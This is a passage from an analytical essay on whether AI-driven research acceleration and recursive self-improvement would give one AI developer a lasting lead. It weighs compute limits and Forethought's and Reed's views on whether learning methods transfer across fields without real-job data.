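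Suppose there is no transfer, B's methods improve sixfold a year, and A's improve twice as fast, which compounds to 36-fold a year. A then gains a factor of six on B each year and reaches the factor of four it needs to lead in mathematics after about nine months. If A's methods improve only 1.4 times as fast as B's, this takes almost two years.

However, METR compares Anthropic with its own past, not with OpenAI. A company gains on its rivals only if AI speeds up its research more than theirs. OpenAI and Google have their own coding models, which are nearly as good as Anthropic's and sometimes better. If research with those models were only 10% slower than Anthropic's, Anthropic would gain a factor of about 1.2 a year, or a little over a month's progress. There is no sign of a runaway lead in the public record so far. Fable 5.2 went five points ahead on the ECI in November, but OpenAI's next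 model roughly tied with it within weeks.

The gap between companies' internal models may be larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when models that Anthropic hasn't released are included. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, so a company that keeps its best coding model for its own researchers makes an otherwise easily copied advantage hard to copy. Anthropic told METR that it had removed details that could help other developers move faster, so it evidently believes that rivals would copy its methods if they knew them.

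Computing power could slow this process, or decide who benefits from it. The five researchers in Forethought's interviews considered a company in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much labour. They guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast, mainly because experiments would still have to wait for chips. Under Cotra's formula, methods would improve 30 times as fast. If half of AI progress came from methods, overall progress would be about 15 times as fast, near the top of the researchers' range. The interviews took place in March 2024, before reasoning models, and five people are a very small sample. But if the researchers are right about chips, a company with slightly worse coding models and many more chips might still do research faster.

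In Interconnects in June 2026, Lambert called the strongest version of the argument overblown. That version holds that recursive self-improvement would give closed developers an unassailable advantage.

### Do the other fields still need practice data?

Even a company with very fast research has to turn its methods into skills. METR's evidence is mostly about tasks with clear answers, so it is little help in judging whether faster research is already improving messier work.

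Forethought argues that it eventually will, because learning algorithms carry over between fields even though trained models often don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master both games. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robots. If AI researchers found a method that learned a job from as little experience as a person needs, the same method would probably work for accounting, medicine and law.

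Data would still matter in the paper's account. During a rapid period of automated research, a company would train its models mainly on AI research and related skills such as mathematics, cybersecurity and software engineering. It would finish with excellent learning methods but little data about most other jobs. Forethought expects the company to collect that data quickly and to automate most work in competitive industries within about a year.

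A lack of data could also delay the research itself. AI systems can learn from enormous amounts of code but few records of how good researchers decide what to try, so companies may have to build practice tasks for much of the research process. Data could also run short once AI systems invent new methods. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. A secret new design would have no such literature, so a model that was excellent at research on Transformers might be much worse at research on their replacement. Forethought thinks companies can solve this by generating their own examples, though doing so would slow them down somewhat.

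Like Depue, Reed argues that more efficient learning can't make up for examples that don't exist, and doubts that one can get good at most things without practising them. Models learned to program from a record of programming itself, but for most other jobs the web contains only descriptions and advice. In Reed's example, there is plenty of strategy advice online for the board game Dominion, and Claude can write persuasively about the game but isn't very good at playing it.

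Reed also thinks simulation can't fill the gap, because researchers need to know whether success in a simulation means success in reality. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accepted. The problem should be worse in business, where the right answer depends on what customers will choose, which nobody knows until a product is on sale.

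Reed's strongest evidence is that developers still rely on narrow practice tasks. Mechanize says each of its environments takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix one observed failure in a frontier model. But this evidence is about current methods, and Forethought's argument is about methods that don't exist yet.

Both agree that a company needs data from real jobs. They disagree mainly about how much data it needs and how soon it could get it. Reed also asks how anyone could tell whether a new learning algorithm was good at learning real jobs without testing it on them. Forethought proposes developing the algorithm on one set of digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government IT systems. If it learned those quickly, it would probably learn other jobs quickly too.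 This seems a good answer for office work done on a computer, but it is weaker for negotiating or running a company, where results come slowly and depend on how other people respond.

If Forethought is right, a lead in coding could become a lead in nearly everything within a year or two, unless rivals' research sped up as much. If Reed is right, the company leading in coding would have the best methods but would lead only in the fields where it had customers or businesses of its own. Owners of data would then have much more bargaining power than they realise, as Reed points out, and could decide which developer led in their industry.

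Specialisation would also depend on the kind of deal companies made with developers. If a bank sold its records outright, they would help the buyer's models serve every bank. Forethought thinks many companies will prefer an exclusive arrangement, in which the developer trains a version of its model on their data and uses it only for them. The developer's general model would then gain nothing from the bank's records, so a hundred such deals could produce a hundred specialised models without making the developer a specialist in banking.
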